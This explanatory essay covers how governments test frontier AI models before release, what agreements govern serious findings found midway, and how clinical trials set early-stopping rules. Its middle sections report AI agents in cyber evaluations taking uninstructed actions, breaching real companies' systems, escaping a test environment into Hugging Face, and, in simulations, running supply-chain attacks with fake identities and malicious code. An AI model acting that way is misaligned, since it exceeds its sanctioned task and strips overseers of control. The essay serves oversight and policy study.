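# What should happen when government testing finds a dangerous AI capability midway

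## What government testing involves and what counts as a finding midway

Government testing of advanced AI models began in November 2023, when the United Kingdom launched the first state body to do it. Government staff get access to a model, often before its launch, and test whether it could materially help someone cause severe harm, for instance by carrying out a cyberattack or making a chemical weapon. They also test how well the model's built-in protections hold. The company that built the model, the developer, usually takes part voluntarily and decides whether to release it. This arrangement works tolerably well when testing ends in a report and the developer has time to act on it. It provides much less guidance for cases where testers find a serious hazard halfway through, a week before launch.

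### Who tests, and what they receive

The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models before and after release and works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). It has no power to block a release. In its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the institute said it was "not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and took no responsibility for what companies do with its results.

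Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), but its five agreements with developers date from the CAISI period. CAISI signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued in updated form. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

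CAISI leads the unclassified evaluations and concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. For other areas, it draws on other agencies through a taskforce called TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. More than ten agencies had joined by May 2026. So when CAISI's testers find something, people from several parts of government may already be involved.

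Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses access. By contrast, a developer can decline to deal with AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Later the same month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that both companies might withhold more models. OpenAI evidently did not stop cooperating, since AISI published tests of a newer OpenAI model in December. Still, a testing body that developers can refuse has to consider, whenever it reacts to a bad result, whether the developer will submit its next model.

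Developers often give government testers a different version of a model from the one the public will use. NIST reports that CAISI frequently receives models with safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are measures that keep users from reaching a dangerous capability, such as a trained refusal or an automatic filter. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) lists several kinds of access the institute wants, including a "helpful only" version without the usual training to refuse, the version meant for release, a way to switch safeguards on and off, and access for fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). The institute also wants regular talks with the company's own evaluators. Testing time is harder to get, and AISI was considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are similar to the final model and available earlier, though it said how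 similar they must be was still an open question.

### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A capability test measures what a model can do without restrictions. In cybersecurity, UK AISI uses narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty to measure single skills, and simulated networks called "cyber ranges" to test whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack on its own. In other fields, evaluators use question sets and, less often, human studies. In these studies, some people attempt a harmless stand-in task with the model and others attempt it with existing tools such as internet search. The difference between the two groups' results is called the uplift. Testers generally want the safeguards off, because if a model refuses a task, they can't tell whether it could have done it.

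A safeguard test leaves a model's protections on and measures how much effort it takes to get past them. A prompt that gets past them is a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak gets a model to produce a whole class of harmful behaviour. In its earliest work, UK AISI found that basic prompting broke a model's safeguards immediately and that more sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours. By its first trends report, in December 2025, the institute was tracking how long its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak. The UK government said then that safeguards were improving but that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way.

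Some tests measure both how much a model helps a novice and where its safeguards fall short. One is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI. Scale ran it on roughly 30 models. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%, FedScoop reported. Even when models recognised a question as potentially dangerous, they still answered it in most cases.

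Neither a dangerous capability nor a weak safeguard is a measure of risk by itself. A weak safeguard matters more when the capability it guards is more dangerous. A dangerous capability behind a strong safeguard may be tolerable in a product that the developer runs on its own servers. It is much less tolerable if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because anyone who downloads them can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

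### One evaluation from access to report

If a developer offers UK AISI a new model three weeks before launch, much of the work should already be done. Under the procedure in *Early lessons*, UK AISI staff design the tests, review them and draft the results report before they start on the new model, a practice they liken to preregistration in science. The draft covers the route to harm that the test represents, the scoring rules, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, and the headline statements they expect to make. It therefore also records what the testers expected, and without that record it would be hard to judge whether a model did more than expected.

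When the model arrives, AISI uses one code name for the company and another for the exercise, and only staff on a named list get access. They tune prompts, tools and supporting software on practice tasks, which they keep separate from the test tasks to avoid overstating the model's ability. The first tier of tests runs automatically, with another AI model grading most of the answers against rubrics from experts. It takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the model looks clearly more capable than its predecessors in a domain of concern, testers spend another one to two weeks on a second tier, which involves custom prompting, new attack strategies and some probing by specialists. A big jump in capability or a worrying second-tier result leads to a third tier, which takes several weeks and involves full expert red-teaming (specialists playing the attacker)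 and possibly an uplift study.

The developer gets the results, ideally in time to act on them, and AISI publishes a selection without the proprietary or security-sensitive parts. Developers often fix the problems that testing finds. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported that both companies described security improvements that followed from joint work by the American and British testers.

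AISI called the tiers a work in progress in 2024, and the timings may well have changed. Even so, a bad early result makes the evaluation longer, while the launch date stays the same. With three weeks available, the testers in this example might finish the second tier but would have no time for the third.

### Three kinds of finding

A finding here is a test result that points to a serious hazard before the planned evaluation is complete. There are three kinds. The published examples below come from finished work, so they illustrate the kind of result but not the timing.

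A capability finding is evidence that a model can do more than the testers expected. AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026), the OpenAI model solved it in five hours, although AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". AISI ran the model with its cyber safeguards disabled, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (UK AISI, 2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged. The sensible first response to such a result is usually more testing.

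A safeguard finding is one in which a model's protections fail. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that investigators at the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of the US Congress, developed detailed plans for terrorist attacks with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The public was already using all four, so there was no launch to delay. The useful response in such a case is to get the details quickly to the people who can fix the safeguard.

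A control finding is one in which the model's own behaviour makes the test unsafe. The term follows *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary practices from NIST's CAISI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. The document defines a control incident as one in which AI agents (systems that act through software tools) take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set. Actions that an outside attacker planted in the agent's instructions do not count. An incident does not have to harm an outsider, and near-misses have a separate category.

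*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, and that days later the White House finalised the voluntary cyber tests that followed from Executive Order 14409. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) links to reports of several incidents, one of them from AISI's own cyber testing. The systems had been instructed only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. In such incidents the first job is to stop the agents, and working out what the result means can wait. An agent that breaks out of its test network has also demonstrated a capability, so one event can require both responses.

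### Why "midway" makes it harder

In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had launched it on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The eleven days between those dates are about as long as AISI allowed in 2024 for a single round of automated tests with reporting. Once weights are published, nobody can recall the copies.

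The evidence was thin, as early evidence tends to be. The trade outlet TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a deliberately vulnerable simulated network in one of ten attempts, after the evaluators had given it initial access. If the attempts were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.3% to about 45%. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of failing its first five attempts, so evaluators who stopped there would more likely than not have seen no successes. Tests can also overstate a capability, for example when an automatic grader passes a wrong answer. UK AISI advises against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

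Some exposure also begins before launch, because developers commonly use a new model inside the company before releasing it to outsiders. Postponing the launch does not prevent this exposure. NIST, NSA and CISA count actions a model takes without instruction during development and evaluation, as well as in ordinary use.

Meanwhile, the testers are holding dangerous material, including a model with its safeguards off, working jailbreaks and perhaps a usable attack plan. UK AISI acknowledged that evaluators' work might itself "lead to AI systems that pose higher risks than the initial systems". Fine-tuning, for example, could do this. An unfinished evaluation leaves all of this material on government machines when more people have a reason to ask for it.

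### Three separate decisions

A call to "stop" after a finding may refer to any of three decisions. The first is whether the evaluation continues, changes or pauses, which is mostly up to whoever runs it. The second is whether the release goes ahead or the developer delays, limits or withdraws access (a hold on release). Governments occasionally impose a hold, as the United States did with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The third is who learns of the result, in how much detail, and when.

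With Kimi K3, continuing the evaluation, releasing the model and sharing the findings were separate decisions, and any one could have been different without changing the others. The evaluation stayed open, with UK AISI planning another round of tests once the weights were public. Moonshot released the weights, and the two agencies published their preliminary result. Moonshot could instead have held back the weights while testing continued, or the agencies could have given the result only to Moonshot and to the people who defend government networks.

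Other cases combine the decisions differently. After the real breaches of 2026, AISI changed its approach and tested GPT-6 Astra for the same behaviour entirely in simulation, where no action could reach a real machine. In 29.2% of the simulations, the model ran supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it relies on (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). It created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. OpenAI released the model, and AISI published the result with a technical report. By contrast, CAISI has completed evaluations of models that remain unreleased, though NIST does not say whether any test result was the reason.

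Treating the three as one decision can do damage. If testers pause an evaluation because an early result frightens them, but the developer keeps its launch date, the model reaches the public with less known about it than if the testers had continued.

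## Agreeing the terms before the test starts

Before a test starts, neither the developer nor the testing body knows whether the result will be bad, so both can judge a proposed rule on its merits. After a finding, the developer has a launch to protect and the testers have a hazard to deal with, so it is a poor time to start negotiating who must notify whom and how long to delay the launch. The agreements now in force provide for access to models but, judging by what is public, contain almost nothing about how to handle a serious finding.

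### The American agreements

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first two agreements in August 2024, a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models "prior to and following their public release". It would also work with each company on research into measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned, with its British counterpart, to give the companies feedback on "potential safety improvements".

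That last phrase is the closest the announcement comes to a finding. It describes routine results well enough, but it does not cover what either side does if testers discover on the fourth day that a model can take over a company's network.

The memoranda may answer this, but no text of any American agreement appears to be public. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, criticized the 2024 agreements for not providing for public transparency about testing and not including all the leading companies.

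By May 2026, when CAISI signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had also renegotiated the two older agreements. NIST attributed this to new directives from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, but didn't list what changed. Its short description says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", which implies that developers decide for themselves what to fix after a bad finding. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, so the engineers best placed to fix a problem may lack the clearance to hear the details. NIST wrote that the drafting left enough flexibility to respond quickly as AI advances. That flexibility is useful when a result surprises everyone, but it also means that the two sides may have to invent a procedure under pressure.

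Microsoft has been more specific about its own agreements, in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. It is working with CAISI to improve adversarial assessments, which probe a system for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse it, and to build shared datasets and workflows for them. With AISI, it is studying how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and the safeguards around them, and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. Most of this is research. Microsoft promised to use what it learns when it designs, tests and deploys its systems, but it announced no commitment to delay a release.

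### The British texts

The British government has published more. Two memoranda between companies and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department, are available in full. Both deal mainly with economic growth, public services and research, and the passages on testing are short.

In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company agrees to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchange more technical information about capabilities and "emerging security risks". The memorandum runs for 36 months. It does not define "priority" or specify how long before a launch the access begins.

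The wording in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is even looser. OpenAI and the government "will collaborate to improve understanding of capabilities and security risks", and this "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information and joint work on safeguards. Both memoranda are "voluntary, not legally binding", and neither has a clause on what happens after a serious finding.

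However, both leave room for separate binding agreements. A company would be unlikely to hand over an unreleased model without a confidentiality contract, so more detailed terms probably exist. They may even include a procedure for bad results, but nobody outside the company and the government can check.

UK AISI denies that it is a regulator or responsible for release decisions. In 2024 it called itself "a secondary check" and said that its feedback came "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy". This position is coherent for a body that cannot give orders, but it means that a developer that postpones a launch on AISI's warning bears the whole loss if the warning was wrong. AISI also keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, which makes it harder for a developer to check a surprising result unless the two sides have agreed in advance what AISI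 will share.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it is the most detailed public statement of how the American government plans to review models before release. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up two things. NIST, CAISI's parent, has a consulting role.

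Section 3(a) calls for a classified process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides this after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer is not entitled to see the threshold. Companies wanted to know early whether models still in development were likely to fall under the scheme, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

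Like a stop criterion, the threshold is set by officials in advance and can be crossed by a test result, but crossing it only brings the model within the arrangements in section 3(b) and doesn't stop anything. The threshold also concerns only cyber capabilities, so giving a novice real help in making a pathogen would not make a model qualify as covered.

Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework, under which a developer can do three things:

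- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order requires the government, as a condition of access, to keep the model confidential and secure, guard against leaks by insiders, protect the developer's intellectual property, and observe limits on use and disclosure. These duties mostly protect the developer. They would also help to contain dangerous test material, though the order leaves the details to the framework.

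The 30 days in the order come before the developer's planned release of the model "to other trusted partners", though press reports usually describe them as a period before public release. If a developer uses the trusted-partner stage, the public launch comes later still. This helps if testers find a hazard midway. On day 25, for example, the model has not yet reached anyone outside the company and the government, and the developer could limit it to a few partners while working on a fix.

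The window is thirty days at most, though, and on AISI's 2024 timings the first two tiers of testing could take almost all of it. If a finding were serious enough to need the third tier, testing would probably run past the window, and section 3 has no provision for extending it.

Under Section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Critics dispute whether the administration has stayed within that limit. Section 5 states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that thinks the NSA director has misjudged its model cannot appeal under the order.

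### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on August 3 that the framework had been ready by the deadline. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, staff went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework. The White House still decided not to publish the framework, and the official explained that the administration did not have to "broadcast" everything unclassified.

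Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. The government would store models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them, and keep detailed logs of who does. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, with no single office in charge. This may be sensible for routine work, but after testers find a dangerous capability, different officials could give the developer different instructions.

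At the August meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Test results are a better guide to the final product when the tested model is nearly the same, but any finding then comes when the developer has the least time to respond and the most to lose from a delay.

The framework also leaves out open-weight models, whose weights the developer publishes. According to Axios, it states that nothing in it restricts such models once they are released. Mark MacCarthy argued in an August article that the review should cover them. The nonprofit Protect Democracy (2026) later filed his article in court, along with others.

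MacCarthy seems to be right, at least about American developers. Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once the weights are out. The exclusion makes more sense for foreign models. A Chinese developer has little reason to give the NSA a month of early access, and a hold would achieve nothing once the weights are public. CAISI can still test such models by other routes, as it did with Kimi K3 in July. But as far as anyone outside knows, the scheme has no place for an American company that plans to publish its weights.

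Protect Democracy asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. Its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), calls for rigorous tests of frontier models but objects to the secrecy. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for access, but not the classified benchmarks. One of its arguments bears on midway findings. After OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, outside evaluators worked on preventing a repeat without knowing whether the government's review tested for that kind of failure.

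The suit has produced very little so far. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the first batch of records ran to 132 pages, with nearly everything of interest blacked out. On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found under a narrowed request, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) described the government's index of them. The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31, and the government now claims a national security exemption for it, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The index cites a draft executive order from May as the framework's legal authority, but the government is withholding that too. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

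The index shows that part of the scheme is operating. Twenty-eight of its records are messages to AI companies, dated between June 25 and September 17, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

Seven pages is enough for a decent procedure for handling serious findings, and the participating companies may already have one. But AISI, other foreign testing bodies and companies that were not at the meeting may not know about it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that these companies would face a complicated choice about whether to opt in.

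### What joint testing has led to

The best public evidence that voluntary testing gets problems fixed comes from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with CAISI and AISI.

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. It found two vulnerabilities that could have let a sophisticated attacker bypass the security protections and remotely control the systems the agent was using. The attack combined ordinary software exploits with a way of hijacking the agent, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report, according to *OpenAI CAISI UK AISI partnership strengthens AI security through joint red teaming*, a summary of the company's post.

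AISI instead tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Its testers had been attacking these safeguards on a weekly cycle since May, using tools that OpenAI does not give the public, according to brainai-pro.pages.dev's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025).

Anthropic gave both institutes several successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. The institutes tested these versions on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic wrote that key findings from the collaboration helped it strengthen its tools against misuse.

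These successes suggest that the arrangements work well for safeguard findings and ordinary security flaws, but they are weaker evidence about harder cases. The accounts come from the companies, which had more reason to publicise a quick fix than a dispute. More importantly, OpenAI and CAISI wanted the same outcome, since the vulnerabilities endangered OpenAI's own customers, and the repair took a day. If testers had instead found that a model could plan and carry out an attack on a power grid, no one-day repair would have been available, and the sensible response might have been to postpone a launch worth a great deal of money. No public case from 2025 shows how the voluntary agreements would have worked in that situation.

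### The case for voluntary terms, and the case against

The 2025 work shows that a developer taking part willingly will supply tools the public never sees, let testers attack successive versions of a safeguard, and meet them every week. A law could compel a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to compel an engineer to tell testers which filter the team doesn't trust. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies in the American scheme may face more probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of their own red-teaming. Frank answers would probably help testers more than another week of access.

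Voluntary terms are also quick to set up and change. CAISI went from two agreements to five, and rewrote the first two, without waiting for a new statute. In 2024, legislators would have struggled to write rules for AI agents that break out of their test environments.

The Congressional Research Service, however, identified three ways the voluntary structure could leave gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. There is already some evidence for each. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. The American framework reportedly excludes open-weight models. By AISI's timings, a full evaluation takes longer than the 30-day window. Developers are also free to leave, and they have the most to gain from leaving when the results are worst, which is when everyone else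 most needs them to stay.

Secrecy adds to the problem because nobody outside can tell whether a developer has kept to the terms, so a developer that breaks them doesn't even risk its reputation. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

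The argument from candour has also weakened since June 2026, when the government used export controls against two of Anthropic's models. A developer may now wonder whether something it tells testers in confidence could lead to a government order. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the episode affects companies' compliance.

Voluntary testing appears to have real benefits, which depend on the developer's willingness to take part but don't require vague or secret terms. A non-binding memorandum can include a telephone number, a list of stop criteria and a 48-hour deadline, so most of what the public texts lack could be added without a new law. Voluntary terms can do little, however, if the developer withdraws.

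### Terms for a serious finding

To deal properly with a dangerous capability found midway through testing, an agreement would need at least the seven terms below. "Partly" in the last column means that some version of the term is public but was not clearly written for a serious finding.

| Term | What it should settle | Publicly known to exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Named contacts | Who on each side answers at any hour, with authority to act | Partly. NIST describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government, but no public text names a person or an emergency role. |
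| Stop criteria | Which results trigger which action | No. The order's classified threshold decides only which models are covered. |
| Deadlines | How long each side has to report, respond and fix | Partly. The order allows up to 30 days of access. No deadline for reporting or fixing is public. |
| Custody of data | Who holds the model, transcripts and jailbreaks, and when they delete them | Partly. The order calls for security duties, and Axios reports secure storage and access logs. Nothing is public about deletion. |
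| Who may be told | Which agencies, companies and allied governments may learn of the result | Partly. The order calls for nondisclosure requirements, but their wording is not public. |
| Retest rights | Whether testers may check a fix before release | In practice only. Anthropic let both institutes test successive versions of its classifiers. |
| Dispute procedure | What happens if the two sides read the result differently | No. |

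Named contacts are the easiest of these terms to agree. The developer's contact needs the authority to delay a launch, or a direct line to someone who has it. Someone in the policy department who would have to find an executive on a Saturday isn't good enough. The testing body also needs one person who speaks for it. This is more pressing under the American framework, which has several reviewers.

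A developer can't plan for a stop criterion it has never seen, but testers have good reason to hide their methods, and the NSA's threshold is classified. A reasonable compromise is to show the developer the criterion and keep the test questions secret. For example, the criterion might be that the model completes the whole simulated attack without help in at least two of ten attempts. Sharing this would let the developer know what triggers a pause without helping it train for the test.

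Deadlines have to cover the testers' access as well as the developer's response. If the access period is 30 days and the finding comes on day 25, the testers would otherwise lose access just as the third tier of testing begins. The agreement should state whether the period extends automatically, by how much, and whether the launch date moves with it.

The custody terms need to cover copying, deletion and retention as well as secure storage. After a finding, the developer will want copies of any working jailbreaks to fix the problem, and may want the testers to delete everything else. But the testers need to keep enough to defend their result if the developer disputes it. The published British text does not address this, because the data clause in the Google DeepMind memorandum is about privacy law and personal data.

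Unless the government has a right to retest, the developer alone decides whether its fix has worked. The present agreements allow CAISI to assess models after release, but by then the public already has access to them. The right to retest should cover the version the developer intends to release, since a fix to an earlier version may not carry over.

A dispute procedure is the hardest term to get, because it bears most directly on the release decision. Under a voluntary agreement, it can't overrule the developer. It could still require a second evaluator, acceptable to both sides, to review the evidence within a few days, and a named executive to give written reasons if the company launches against the testers' advice. A company confident in its model should be able to accept both conditions. If a company refuses them before the test starts, the testing body learns something useful about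 how it would respond to a finding.

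## How clinical trials decide when to stop early

Clinical trials face a similar problem. Results arrive gradually, and somebody has to decide whether to act on an early result that looks alarming or very promising before the study is complete. Statisticians began publishing formal methods for this decision in the 1950s, and large trials now commonly write one into the plan before enrolling anyone. They also tend to have a committee that sees the results early and a regulator that can order a stop. AI testing has no settled equivalent of these methods, committees or regulators.

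### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Suppose a trial compares a new drug with a placebo and the drug does nothing. Analysts usually summarise the result as a z-score, the observed difference between the groups divided by its standard error. If they analyse the data only once, at the end, the z-score will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 by chance 5% of the time, which is the conventional significance level. If they look several times and stop at the first score beyond either threshold, each look raises the probability that they will wrongly conclude the drug has an effect.

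The University of Washington's lecture slides *Interim Monitoring* (2023) show how much equally spaced looks at the data raise the false alarm rate. The rate is 8.3% with two looks, 14.2% with five, 19.3% with ten and 24.8% with twenty, and it reaches 100% with unlimited looks.

Five independent tests at the 5% level would give a 22.6% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁵). The chance is lower for five looks at the same trial because each look includes all the earlier patients, so successive z-scores are correlated. This correlation is weaker when the looks are far apart. With one look after 10 patients and another after 10,000, the two results are almost independent, and the chance of a false positive is close to 9.75% (1 − 0.95²).

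Klim McPherson explained the problem to doctors in a two-page note in 1974. He calculated that a trial that checks its data ten times could keep its overall false-positive rate at 5% by using a threshold of 1.07% at each check. According to *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025), statisticians then argued for two decades about how strict the threshold should be at early checks, and most came to favour conservative rules only around the end of the 1990s.

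### Three boundaries for five looks

A stopping boundary is a list of z-scores, one for each look at the data. To stop the trial at a given look, the result must pass the z-score for that look. The three classic boundaries differ in how much evidence they require early on. The values below are for five equally spaced looks and a two-sided 5% level, with equivalent p-values in brackets. The Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming p-values come from Zhang's *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials*.

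| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.413 (0.0158) | 4.562 (0.000005) | 3.00 (0.0027) |
| 2 | 2.413 (0.0158) | 3.226 (0.0013) | 3.00 (0.0027) |
| 3 | 2.413 (0.0158) | 2.634 (0.0084) | 3.00 (0.0027) |
| 4 | 2.413 (0.0158) | 2.281 (0.0225) | 3.00 (0.0027) |
| 5 | 2.413 (0.0158) | 2.040 (0.0413) | 1.96 (0.0500) |

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look. This makes early stopping fairly easy, but a trial that runs to the end and finishes with a p-value of 0.03 has to report a negative result. For a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, a five-look Pocock design needs up to 21% more patients than a trial with no interim looks, compared with 3% more for O'Brien–Fleming. If the drug works, though, the Pocock trial uses fewer patients on average because it tends to stop sooner. Pocock recommends against his own procedure, according to the University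 of Washington slides.

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary starts very high and is divided by the square root of the look number, so the second value is 4.562/√2 and the fifth is 4.562/√5. At the first look, only a result that chance would produce about five times in a million is enough to stop the trial. This strictness suits trials because early patients may be unrepresentative and staff may still be learning the protocol. By the last look, the threshold is close to the ordinary 1.96, so the trial has given up very little by looking early.

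Haybittle–Peto is the simplest. It uses a z-score threshold of 3 at each interim look and 1.96 at the final one. In this original form, the overall false alarm rate can go slightly above 5%. A later version uses a p-value threshold of 0.001 at each interim look and subtracts the false alarm probability already used from the final p-value threshold. The method works whatever the timing of the looks. Its weakness is that the threshold drops suddenly at the end. A trial with a z-score of 2.9 at the fourth of five looks continues, but if the score then falls to 2.1 at the fifth, the investigators declare success on weaker evidence than they had just found insufficient.

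The choice of stopping boundary can change whether a trial stops early. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* (2025) reanalyzed a completed trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The reanalysis included futility boundaries, which stop a trial that is unlikely to show a benefit. At the second interim analysis, a Pocock design would have stopped the trial for futility, while an O'Brien–Fleming design would have continued it.

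### One interim analysis, worked

Zhang describes a trial in which 30% of patients respond to the standard treatment, and the investigators want a 90% chance of detecting an improvement to 45%. With four looks at the data and an O'Brien–Fleming boundary, they need 222 patients per group and look after about every 56 patients in each group. The boundary values for the four looks are 4.05, 2.86, 2.34 and 2.02, in that order.

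Suppose that at the first look 17 of 56 patients have responded to the standard treatment and 28 of 56 to the new one, or 30% against 50%. The difference is 0.196, and the pooled response rate is 45/112, or 0.402, which gives a standard error of √(0.402 × 0.598 × 2/56) = 0.093. The z-score is 2.12, with a p-value of 0.034. An analyst using the ordinary 5% threshold would stop the trial here and announce that the new treatment is better. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, the trial would continue unless at least 39 of the 56 patients on the new treatment had responded.

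Suppose the same percentages hold at the second look, with 34 and 56 responders out of 112. The difference is still 0.196, but the standard error has fallen to 0.066, and the z-score has risen to 3.00, which crosses the boundary of 2.86.

### Alpha spending

The classic boundaries assume a fixed number of looks at the data at set intervals, but committees meet when their members are free, and patients fall ill at unpredictable times. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed that investigators choose in advance how much of the permitted false alarm rate, which statisticians call alpha, can be used up by each stage of the trial. The investigators then calculate each boundary when they reach it.

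Progress is measured by the information fraction, *t*, which in a survival trial is the number of deaths so far divided by the number planned. A common spending rule, which behaves much like O'Brien–Fleming, is:

α(*t*) = 2[1 − Φ(2.2414/√*t*)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the total chance of a false claim of benefit is capped at 2.5%. The University of Washington slides apply the rule to a trial planned for 200 deaths. If the first look comes at the 58th death, *t* is 0.29, the cumulative chance allowed is about 0.003% and the boundary is 4.00. At the 110th death, *t* is 0.55, the cumulative chance allowed is 0.25% and the boundary is 2.81. At the end, the full 2.5% is allowed and the boundary is 1.97.

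Investigators don't have to fix the number of interim analyses in advance, but the timing must not depend on the results. If a committee calls an extra meeting because the last results looked interesting, the trial's limit on the false positive rate is no longer guaranteed.

*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) advises treating stopping boundaries as guides rather than automatic rules, considered alongside everything else known about the trial. This seems right, provided that the people interpreting them have no stake in the result.

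### The data monitoring committee

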